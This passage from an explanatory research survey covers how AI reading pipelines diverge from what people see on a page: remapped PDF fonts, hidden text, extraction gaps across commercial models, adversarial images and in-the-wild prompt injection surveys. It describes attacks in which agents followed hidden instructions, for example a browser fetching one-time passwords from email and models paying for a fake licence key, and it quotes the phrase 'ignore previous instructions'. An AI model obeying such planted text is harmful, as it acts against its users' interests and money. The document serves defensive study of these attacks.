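| What the model receives | Do machine-only messages reach it? | Do human-only messages reach it? |
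|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | Yes | No |
| Extracted text | Remapped text does; the extractor may remove other hidden text | No |
| Accessibility tree | Remapped text does; the browser removes some other hidden text | No |
| Screenshot | No | Yes, if the model can read them |
| Mixture | Yes, if the text part includes them | Yes, if the model can read them |

Honest pages can contain human-only text too. Vardanyan writes that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva work mainly on a canvas, an area that a script fills with pixels, so their individual elements don't appear in the DOM or the accessibility tree. An agent that reads only text may miss most of what its user sees there.

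### What current products read

Browser agents differ widely in how they read pages, and vendors do not always explain how theirs work. Playwright MCP and Chrome DevTools MCP, two common tools that let a model operate a browser, supply the accessibility tree. OpenAI has not disclosed how its Atlas browser reads pages, but in October 2025 Vardanyan watched it struggle for minutes to select a date in a calendar with tiny cells. Vardanyan took this as a sign that it worked from screenshots.

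Perplexity's Comet browser read text that its users could not see. Vardanyan describes a test in which the security team at Brave, another browser maker, hid instructions in white text and HTML comments. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the instructions, which included fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

The documentation is clearer for PDFs. OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs* says that the company's API (the interface other software uses to access its models) extracts the text and an image of each page, and sends both to any model that accepts images. For Word documents, it sends only the text. This could help explain why Tritium's altered contract misled fewer services as a PDF than as a Word file.

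Anthropic also gives Claude both an image of each PDF page and its extracted text. In the Claude app, however, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*. A lawyer who uploads a 120-page contract therefore gets an answer based entirely on the stored text.

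When a user uploads several documents to ChatGPT Enterprise, at most 110,000 tokens of their text go directly to the model, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. Any text beyond that goes only to a search index.

### Twenty-five ways for a PDF to have two texts

Liu and Ming measured how much the reading pipeline matters for PDFs. They used a machine-readable description of the format to generate 532 groups of test files on which programs might disagree. In 72 groups, PDF programs extracted different text from the same file. Many of these differences shared a cause with others, so they reduced them to 25 distinct mismatches between the drawn page and the extracted text, which they call *extraction gaps*. They found no close precedent for 14 of these in earlier attacks on language models.

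The gaps fall into four families. *Semantic overrides* use ToUnicode or ActualText to declare false text for visible letters. *Hidden text* is in the file but doesn't appear on the visible page. *Reading-order gaps* change the order of visible words. *Font-decoding gaps* leave out font information, so the extractor has to guess which characters the shapes represent.

Liu and Ming tested 16 programs. Ten can both draw a page and extract its text, so each could be compared with its own picture of the page. The other six prepare text for use by other software, such as a language model. The table separates ToUnicode remapping from the two ActualText gaps:

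| Type of gap | Number of gaps | Programs affected per gap, of the 10 that also draw pages | Programs affected per gap, of the 6 that prepare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToUnicode remapping | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| ActualText | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Hidden text | 11 | 3–10 | 4–6 |
| Reading order | 3 | 3–6 | 1–3 |
| Font decoding | 8 | 2–9 | 1–5 |

ToUnicode remapping worked on all six text-preparation programs, which is the most important result for language models. All six ignored ActualText, so a false ActualText entry had no effect. The font-decoding gaps were much less consistent because each program guesses differently.

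All 16 programs had gaps, from 9 in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in PDFium, an open-source PDF library. Acrobat also failed to export any usable text from several of the other 16 files, but Liu and Ming counted those failures separately, so the 9 does not include them.

### Seven services, with and without the gaps

In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested whether seven commercial services would answer using a document's extracted text when it differed from the text a person sees. They asked each service for a short summary of a news article or for a specific detail in a document. One document displays the review code "LARK-27", but its extracted text has "XQ9" added to the end. A model that includes "XQ9" in its answer has used text that a person cannot see.

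They made ten separate API calls for each test and counted a gap as exposed if any attack using it succeeded at least once. Most gaps that worked at all worked nearly every time. In the question tests, 96 of the 100 exposed combinations of gap and service succeeded in at least eight of ten calls. In the summary tests, 65 of 69 did.

As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gap from every document, kept the visible text and the question the same, and ran 1,260 more tests. None produced the false claim or answer, so the models had gotten them from the altered files.

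The number of exposed gaps varied between services, and between each vendor's API and its web chat:

| Service | API, out of 25 | Web chat, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

These totals count kinds of mismatch, not how likely a service is to misread an altered document. They are also a poor measure of how services handle fonts, because hidden text accounts for most of the gaps in some services. Through its API, Gemini 3 repeated false text from 10 of the 11 hidden-text gaps but none of the eight font-decoding gaps. GLM-5.1 did so for all 11 hidden-text gaps and one font-decoding gap. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 repeated false text from all three semantic overrides, including ToUnicode remapping.

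### One model, several pipelines

Three Claude models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had exactly the same 15 gaps out of 25. The best explanation is that all three received their text from the same software. If the outcome depended on a model's ability to judge a document, the stronger models should have done better. There are more than three million ways to choose 15 gaps out of 25, although some gaps are easier to exploit than others, which makes a match more likely.

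Changing the software can also change the result for a single model. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Three of the four gaps that disappeared involved text hidden by being placed off the page, made tiny or given no height. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, had 18 gaps and also lacked those three. The overrides and most of the font-decoding gaps remained in both cases, which suggests that the updates removed text with odd sizes or positions but did not check whether letters matched their shapes.

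The web chat figures are weaker evidence. Liu and Ming ran those tests by hand, and for Qwen they had to use a different model from the one in the API. They could also see only the services' answers, so they had to infer how the services produced them.

The researchers could directly inspect the text passed to the model in Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on a personal computer. Ollama passed on the wrong text for 16 gaps and LM Studio for 17. Running a model locally keeps a document away from cloud services, but the model still depends on whichever extractor the program uses.

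The same test files can help identify an unknown extractor. In one file, a person sees "ABC", while the pypdf library returns the internal names of the three shapes, MuPDF returns "CAB", and several others return "ABC". Four such tests in a four-page file were enough to distinguish all 16 programs. A company could use files like these to learn what its vendor's software passes to the model, although updates and later clean-up of the text can make the result less certain.

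### Protection that ended on long documents

Gemini's web chat was the only service with no exposed gaps in the main test, which used one-page files. Liu and Ming concluded that it probably converted pages to images. They then added harmless pages in front of the altered one. At 40 and 80 pages, all 25 attacks still failed, but at 120 pages, 21 succeeded, including ToUnicode remapping and all 11 kinds of hidden text.

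The web chat did not indicate that it had begun reading the file differently. Liu and Ming suspect that the change saves money, since the cost of processing images rises with the number of pages. More gaps also worked in the long document than in a short one sent through Gemini's API, where only 12 did. A company that tested this service with a few short files would have reached the wrong conclusion about its long contracts.

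Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) found a similar divide between text and images when they tested remapped glyphs alone. They gave six platforms PDFs that looked the same as ordinary documents but contained different text. Most of the systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that used OCR returned the right text. Some of the affected models can accept images, but this does not help if the pipeline gives them only text. Luo and colleagues recommend rendering a PDF and reading the image when security matters.

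### Does it help to supply both?

A model that receives both the text and an image of a page has enough information to notice when they differ, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that models often don't. According to OpenAI's and Anthropic's current documentation, their APIs supply both for PDFs. If the APIs already did so in March 2026, the models had images showing the correct text when GPT-5.4 repeated false text from 21 gaps and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 15.

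This is less surprising for hidden text than for a changed word, because hidden text doesn't contradict anything in the picture, and a model has little reason to check that every sentence it has read also appears there. But GPT-5.4 also repeated text from ToUnicode remapping, where the picture shows different words in the same place.

Giving a web agent screenshots as well as text did not clearly change how often planted instructions succeeded in one test. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared two versions of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted instructions succeeded in 9 of 104 tests when the agent read only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received screenshots. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about 10.

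### How well do models read pictures of text?

Replacing text with images is only useful if the model can read them. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, gave more than 30 models the same 1,500 questions in two forms, once as ordinary text and once as an image of that text. Most models did worse with the images, but the size of the drop varied greatly:

| Model | Correct with text | Correct with images | Difference in points |
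|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | −11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | −13.7 |

Larger models were not always better at this. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with only about 7 billion parameters, lost just 0.3 points. The text's appearance also affected accuracy. In preliminary tests with two smaller models, accuracy was lowest with 9-point type and usually highest between 32 and 48 points. Common fonts such as Arial and Times New Roman gave similar results, while a font that imitates handwriting lowered accuracy.

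The drop in accuracy has to be weighed against the risk of an altered document. Let a be the model's accuracy with text, b its accuracy with images and p the share of documents that someone has altered. Suppose that an altered document always misleads a model that reads text, and never affects one that reads images. The first model is right on (1 − p)a of all documents and the second on b, so reading images gives more correct answers when

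p > 1 − b/a.

By the benchmark's figures, reading the text gives more correct answers overall than looking at the image if fewer than about 2% of documents are altered for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about 17% for GPT-5.2. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but an attacker will choose the documents where a mistake helps them most. The benchmark also tests general knowledge and reasoning, so a model might lose less accuracy by looking at the image when it only has to find a clause in a contract.

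Copying a document exactly is a different skill from answering questions about it. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* reports that models silently fix typos, replace words with synonyms and correct misspelled names. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, began with Google's Gemini and found the same tendency in every conversion tool it examined. Such errors are hard to notice because the result reads well, yet in a contract a "corrected" name could refer to a different person.

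### Attacks that work through the picture

A screenshot omits text that isn't visible on the page, but it keeps any instruction that is. *Mind the Web* (2025) explains that instructions in blog comments, reviews or social media posts can reach agents that read the DOM, screenshots or both. Instructions inside an image can reach only agents that use images. An agent that switches from text to screenshots therefore loses some protection against attackers who can upload a picture but can't edit the page.

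A model may also see text that a person overlooks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples. In one, the Comet browser processed screenshots containing text too faint for people to notice. In the other, instructions became visible only when software shrank an image. So even when a model looks at the rendered page, it may not see the same words as a person, particularly if software changes the image afterwards.

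Other attacks contain no words. They alter an image's pixels so that a model misinterprets it, although a person sees an ordinary picture. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested this on agents that select items from a web page, for example while shopping. The attacker controlled a single image, such as a product photo, and wanted the agent to choose that product.

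Han and colleagues tested the attack on 2,250 tasks, using six models and pages from 13 public websites. They counted a success only if the browser carried out the attacker's chosen action. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of tests on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that needs only an advertising slot or a merchant's product image on an otherwise trustworthy site.

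For both methods, the attacker needs full access to a model's internals while preparing the image, so they mainly threaten agents built on open models. Han and colleagues found that their images also worked on some models they had not used to prepare them. Glyph remapping doesn't require this access, because anyone who knows that a service reads stored text can alter that text without knowing which model will receive it.

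### What a screenshot leaves out

A page's image leaves out some useful information. A button labelled "Continue" looks the same whether it leads to a bank or a criminal's website, because the address is in the HTML. A person can usually check the address by moving the pointer over the button, but a model given only a single screenshot cannot.

Zhang and colleagues built 360 web pages to test this problem. Each had an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, whose button led to a fake login page, a permission request or an unwanted download. Attackers could revise the pop-up up to ten times in response to the agent's defences. The attacks succeeded in about 92% of tests, both against agents that used only screenshots and against agents that also received a list of the page's elements.

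The list gave each element's role and label but not the address the button led to, so neither kind of agent received the most important evidence. The similar results therefore do not show that reading the text is useless.

### Which risks change?

When someone asks a model about a contract, giving it images of the pages removes a serious risk. The model reads "Maryland" where the person does, and words hidden in comments, blank shapes or white text never reach it. The main new risk is misreading, which could be significant with small print or a model that handles images poorly. Pixel attacks seem a smaller concern, because they were designed to change an agent's next action and a plain contract has few pictures to hide them in.

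The choice is harder for an agent that browses the web. Images would have let the assistants in LayerX's test see the dangerous command, but they also let an advertiser or a seller influence what an agent clicks. Such an agent still needs link addresses from the page's code, but it could use the code only for those and read the words from the image. A remapped font then cannot change what the agent reads, though it can still be misled by a pop-up.

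## How often are remapped fonts and hidden instructions used in practice?

Criminals have used remapped fonts to get phishing pages past filters, and some websites use them to stop software from copying their text. A survey of 1.2 billion web addresses found hidden instructions to language models on about one page in 124,000. The main surveys and incident reports of 2026 contain no confirmed case of a remapped font used against a language model outside a test or demonstration, but most of them could not have detected one.

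### Fonts against filters and scrapers

The fake bank login page that Proofpoint described in January 2019 is a clear case of criminals using a remapped font. Its source text was scrambled by a simple letter substitution, and a custom font displayed each stored letter as the one the victim was meant to see. People could read the page, but an ordinary text filter that searched the source for the bank's usual wording found nonsense. Phishing pages often unscramble such text with a script, which a filter can look for, but this page had no such script because the font unscrambled the text.

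Some publishers and listing sites use the same method against scrapers, which are programs that copy text from websites in bulk. A shop could store a price of $35 as two meaningless codes and supply a font that draws them as 3 and 5. Customers would see the price, but a competitor's scraper would collect only the codes. A detector that compares the stored text with the rendered text would flag the shop's page as readily as the criminals' page, even though the shop isn't deceiving its customers. Blind customers would also miss the price, because their screen readers receive the codes.

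### Exams that chatbots misread

Teachers can use remapped glyphs to help detect students who give an exam to a chatbot. *IntegrityShield* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that alters the stored text of a PDF exam without changing its appearance. It combines remapped glyphs with invisible text and text outside the visible page. For each multiple-choice question, the tool picks a wrong answer and changes the stored text to steer a model towards it. A student who gives many of these wrong answers may have copied them from a chatbot. The researchers warn against treating the pattern as proof of cheating and recommend a follow-up, such as a short oral check.

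They tested the tool on 30 exams with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An exam counted as blocked if the model gave no usable answers:

| Method | Exams blocked, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Tiny white text | 3.5–7.2% |
| Remapped glyphs alone | 81.9–86.3% |
| IntegrityShield, lighter version | 90.1–91.2% |
| IntegrityShield, stronger version | 91.7–93.6% |

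Remapped fonts alone produced most of the effect. However, the first two rows are not a fair comparison of fonts with white text, because the remapped glyphs changed the questions, while the white text left the questions intact and was meant to influence the answers.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. A single run over 30 exams could block 28 of them (93.3%) or 29 (96.7%), but not 93.6%, so the percentages must come from repeated runs or a different way of counting. The paper also reports that models gave the planted answer to 91–93% of questions with the stronger version. A model that gives no usable answers to most exams can't give the planted answer to most questions, unless the 91–93% covers only the few exams it did answer. The clearest result is the drop in accuracy, from about 94–97% on the original exams to 3–8% on the altered ones.

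Shekhar and colleagues simulated the cheating and did not test the tool in a real course or against software that converts the PDF to images, which should defeat the remapped glyphs. A student who uses a screen reader could hear the altered question instead of the printed one, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test screen readers.

### Instructions from a conference to its reviewers' chatbots

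*IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in academic publishing, where some reviewers upload a paper to a chatbot and submit its output as their own review. Their tool adds instructions to the PDF as invisible text or through the format's ActualText feature, rather than by remapping fonts. Some instructions tell the chatbot to refuse or give a warning, while others tell it to include certain phrases in the review so that organisers can recognise it later.

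From January to March 2026, Ma and colleagues tested the tool on the websites of five chatbots, using 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals. The best method placed invisible text underneath ordinary lines. It produced a refusal or warning in 76% of tests and the chosen phrases in 84%. A method that put ActualText in a page's header or footer had success rates of 50% and 54%.

All six text-preparation programs in Liu and Ming's study ignored ActualText, but in Ma and colleagues' tests of the ActualText method, the chatbot Doubao refused or gave a warning 95% of the time and the chatbot Kimi 19%. Testing common extraction programs is therefore not enough to predict what a particular chatbot will read.

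At least one conference has used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used language models. According to Ma and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICML rejected the submissions of 398 such reviewers in 2026. For each paper's instructions, the organisers chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs.

The chance of a false accusation depends on how often honest reviewers use the phrases, which that number does not measure. Ma and colleagues searched 90,034 reviews from another conference for "In summary" and "Specifically" and found both in 0.05% of them, or about 45 reviews. Longer phrases almost never appeared together. A detector of hidden instructions would also flag ICML's papers, even though the organisers added the instructions themselves.

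### A survey of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives the most detailed count of instructions on the web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches and removed pages that only discussed the subject, such as tutorials and news stories. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly equivalent to websites), or about one host in 87,000.

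The researchers found more instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The additional pages can't be used to estimate how common the instructions are, because the researchers collected only pages that matched their search.

| Location | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page | 7,887 | 51% |
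| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 30% |

About 70% of the instructions were in the first four places, which browsers do not normally display on the page. A site owner can use these places to address only software, without making a remapped font.

The instructions had a mixture of purposes, and some had more than one:

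| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The survey classes disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had instructions of both kinds, since the two host counts add up to 3,659. One text tells a model to return random numbers and then states that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property to the public domain. Its author is probably trying to keep scrapers away. Other instructions are jokes, such as a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Some job advertisements ask AI systems to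 identify themselves in the application.

Only 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, so a filter for known wording could catch most of this collection. Many instructions also stay online for a long time. Among the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction. Instructions in ordinary page elements disappear faster. About a third had gone by January 2026, in some cases because a job advertisement had closed or a form had changed.

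### What the survey could not see

A search of stored text can find a machine-only message whatever font the page uses. If a page stores "ignore previous instructions" but displays a copyright notice, the search will find the instruction. The search can't find a human-only message, because the words people see are not in the stored text. It would also miss a contract that stores "Delaware" and displays "Maryland", since neither word is a known attack phrase.

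The researchers acknowledge that they could also miss instructions in other languages, unfamiliar wording, and pages that show special content only to AI agents. They report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to override the model's task, but this is partly because many of the search phrases were commands to ignore earlier instructions.

The researchers opened the pages in Chrome and ran ten checks to find out whether people could see the instructions in ordinary page elements. The checks tested the text's size, colour, transparency and position, and whether something else covered it. None compared the displayed letter shapes with the stored characters, so a remapped instruction of normal size and colour would pass all ten and probably count as visible.

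The researchers could check 2,939 of the 4,608 instructions, and classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible. Any instruction hidden only by a font would most likely be among the 236. Running OCR on screenshots of those pages could have shown whether any were there, but the survey reports no such test.

The survey may also overstate how many instructions were hidden. It counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. Most people can read medium grey text on white, which has a contrast of about 3.9 to 1.

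A survey based only on Common Crawl would be even less likely to find remapped fonts. The archive mainly stores the HTML of pages, not their font files, so it usually can't show what a visitor saw.

### How often did models obey?

The researchers also tested whether instructions from the web worked. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. People checked every response from the 5,200 trials.

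| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models were the most vulnerable, at 8% on plain text. Closed-weight models, including GPT-5.4, followed 5 instructions in 800 trials. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

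The HTML and full responses were sometimes too long for a model to process, but these failures do not explain most of the difference. Excluding them raises the HTML success rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The researchers suggest that markup helps a model recognise that an instruction was hidden, for instance in a comment or in white text.

Plain text is the closest match for a remapped font, since the instruction would be in ordinary page text with no suspicious size or colour. The 3.9% may be too low for instructions that reach the model, because software that strips a page down to plain text normally discards its headers and comments, so some of these trials may have contained no instruction.

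Still, the rates are far below many of those in the laboratory tests of hidden fonts. Those tests used instructions written for a particular task, while many of the instructions on the web are pranks or general complaints about scraping.

### Pranks, headers and false matches

For *AI threats in the wild*, Google also searched Common Crawl for known prompt injection phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches, including many in research papers on the subject. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining text included pranks, helpful guidance, search engine optimisation, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks. Most of the attempts came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, according to a passage from the study in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained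 instructions for an AI agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought this simple attack was unlikely to work.

Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish an estimate of how common they were, so the rise could represent many new pages or only a few.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) also found more guidance for AI systems than attacks on them in 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header aimed at AI systems, 7,271 used it to point those systems to another resource, such as a file written for AI agents. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those sent pranks.

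Another 1,709 sites matched the scan's keywords without addressing AI. Andrews calculates that a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them. None of the three Claude models tested acted on test headers by default, but they did in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

### Fraud and attempts to influence decisions

A smaller number of pages try to steal money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and asked agents to rank it as the official site. The attackers placed the instructions off-screen or in structured data.

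Zscaler tried both sites on 26 models in its own test environment. Four models made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but no model did when Zscaler also gave it the real site for comparison.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another company, Forcepoint, found similar payment instructions. One contained every detail of a PayPal transaction. Another text appeared on many sites and may have been a test of which AI systems were vulnerable.

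Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 13 cases in detail. The most elaborate was a page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The attempts used off-screen and transparent text, zero-width characters, look-alike letters and other methods. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertising reviewer.

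Unit 42 also found that 37.8% of the injections in its data were visible, often at the bottom of a page where few people look. In the survey of 1.2 billion addresses, only 8% of the instructions the researchers could check on the page were visible. The two groups collected pages differently and used different definitions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

Other instructions target systems that make decisions about the instructions' author. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company discovered scripts containing hidden instructions meant to influence its own threat detection.

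Hidden instructions have also appeared in court filings. Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts, report that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in filings and added more after being caught. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, also mentions a US court filing with white text on a white background. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned a year earlier that one side could use invisible text to instruct a court's AI tool without the judge knowing.

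### Has anyone used a remapped font against a language model?

None of these reports confirms such a case outside tests and demonstrations. The phishing page used a remapped font to evade text filters, and the hidden text in the court filing was white. Teachers may have tried IntegrityShield's public demo on real exams, but Shekhar and colleagues report only simulated use.

The large surveys are weak evidence that nobody has used remapped fonts this way, because they relied on phrase searches and did not cover fonts. The case studies are somewhat stronger evidence, because Unit 42 and Zscaler looked closely at how individual pages hid their text and describe simpler methods. But they examined only pages they had already noticed, and a contract with one altered word would give them little reason to look.

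Attackers also have little need for remapped fonts while simpler methods work. White text or an HTML comment takes a minute to write, while a remapped font takes more effort and mainly helps against filters that look for suspicious formatting. Remapped fonts may become more attractive as more reading pipelines remove tiny, transparent and off-screen text. The phishing page shows that criminals were willing to make them in 2018 to get past a filter.

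## Can statistical tests for hidden messages find remapped text?

Statistical tests can find remapped text if the stored characters are scrambled, but not if they form ordinary prose. If the font only swaps each letter for another, a program can work out the visible words without the font. But the tests would miss a contract that stores "Delaware" and displays "Maryland", because the stored text is ordinary. Classifiers that look for planted instructions can catch some machine-only messages, but they don't show whether a person can see the instruction, and most of them flag many legitimate pages.

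The tests come from *steganalysis*, the detection of hidden messages, and from similar work on covert channels. They usually start with a statistical description of ordinary images, text or network traffic and measure how far a new sample differs from it. A test works only if hiding the message changes the quantity it measures.

### Hidden messages in photographs

A greyscale photograph stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. A common way to hide a message is to overwrite the last binary digit of some of these numbers, which changes each by at most 1. The changes are too small to see, and the last binary digits of a photograph look almost random even without a hidden message, so examining them alone reveals little.

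Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, found a more sensitive measure. Their method takes small groups of neighbouring pixels and adds up the differences between neighbours to get each group's roughness. It then changes some of the pixels in two ways. A *flip* swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, just as a hidden message does. A *shifted flip* swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. Here is the effect on the middle pixel of a group of three:

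| Group | Roughness | After a flip | After a shifted flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 (original) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100, 101, 100 (after hiding a bit) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In an untouched photograph, the two kinds of flip make groups rougher about equally often. In the second row, the flip undoes the message's change and smooths the group, while the shifted flip makes it even rougher. Over thousands of groups, a hidden message widens the gap between how often the two flips make groups rougher, and the size of that gap indicates the message's length.

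Fridrich and colleagues tried the method on 331 photographs without messages, and its estimates varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. They also used three steganography programs to fill 5% of the available space in a colour photograph. This should change about 2.5% of the values, since half of those used for the message already end in the right digit. The method's estimates ranged from 2.4% to 2.9%. Fridrich and colleagues put the limit of detection at about 0.005 bits per pixel, so a photograph of a million pixels could hide about 625 characters of plain text without this method detecting them.

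Newer detectors are neural networks that learn from examples. *StegGNN* (2026) describes a system for hiding data in images and reports that one such detector needed at least 100 pairs of original and altered images to exceed 95% accuracy against that system. A detector trained on photographs from one source may do worse on photographs from another, a problem called cover-source mismatch. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) reduces this problem by using a small set of unlabelled images from the new source to build training data that resembles them.

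### Secret timing in network traffic

A program can also send a secret message through the delays between network packets. Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, tested ways to detect three such channels:

- *IPCTC* sends a packet in a time slot for a 1 and sends nothing for a 0.
- *TRCTC* reuses delays recorded from real traffic, taking them from one half of the recorded range for a 0 and from the other half for a 1.
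- *JitterBug*, a device inside a keyboard, leaks what a person types by delaying keypresses by up to 20 milliseconds.

Their two tests use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The first test sorts delays into 65,536 bins, with widths chosen so that ordinary traffic fills them evenly. Entropy is highest when the bins fill evenly, so a channel that shifts the delays lowers the entropy. With four bins, for example, ordinary traffic would have an entropy of 2 bits, and a channel that changed the shares in each bin to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 would lower it to 1.75.

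The second test, *corrected conditional entropy*, measures how hard it is to predict each delay from the ones before it. It sorts the delays into only five bins and includes a correction because short samples make traffic look more predictable than it is. Ordinary web traffic scored 1.96 on average. TRCTC scored 2.22, close to the maximum of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, because it replays real delays in random order.

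Gianvecchio and Wang compared these tests with two older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two distributions of delays, and the regularity test looks for traffic whose variability stays unusually constant. They ran each test on 100 samples of 2,000 packets, with cutoffs meant to flag 1% of ordinary samples:

| Test | IPCTC detected | TRCTC detected | JitterBug detected |
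|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The paper's printed cutoff for JitterBug must be a mistake. It flags entropy scores of 21.20 or less, but ordinary traffic averaged 19.42, so it would flag far more than 1% of ordinary traffic. The detection rate is still believable because JitterBug's average score was 9.43.

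Together, the two entropy tests catch all three channels, though neither does alone. Flagging a sample when either test raises an alarm could produce false alarms on up to 2% of ordinary samples. Both tests are needed because TRCTC keeps the usual mix of delays but breaks their order, while JitterBug shifts the delays slightly but largely keeps their order. Scrambled text similarly keeps some of the statistics of English and loses others.

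### Counting letters in scrambled text

Suppose a page's font displays stored letters as different ones, so a reader sees "the tea is in the teapot" while software reads "qxm qmb wc wj qxm qmbvrq". A language model can calculate how probable a piece of text is, and it would give this string a very low score. A low score shows only that the text is unusual, because product codes, encrypted data and text in a language the model wasn't trained on would also score low.

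A much older measure can distinguish scrambled English from random letters. The *index of coincidence*, which the American cryptographer William Friedman introduced in the 1920s, is the probability that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. If letter i occurs nᵢ times in a text of N letters, then

IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The index of coincidence is about 0.067 for English, where e and t are common and q and z are rare. For random letters it is 1/26, or about 0.038.

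The example sentence has these counts:

| Visible letter | t | e | h | a | i | s | n | p | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored letter | q | m | x | b | w | c | j | v | r |
| Count | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 19 letters, the index is

(5×4 + 4×3 + 2×1 + 2×1 + 2×1) / (19×18) = 38/342 ≈ 0.111.

The result is the same for the visible and stored sentences because a one-to-one substitution replaces letters without changing their counts. It is above the English average because this short sentence repeats several words. Scrambled text also compresses about as well as the original because repeated words stay repeated.

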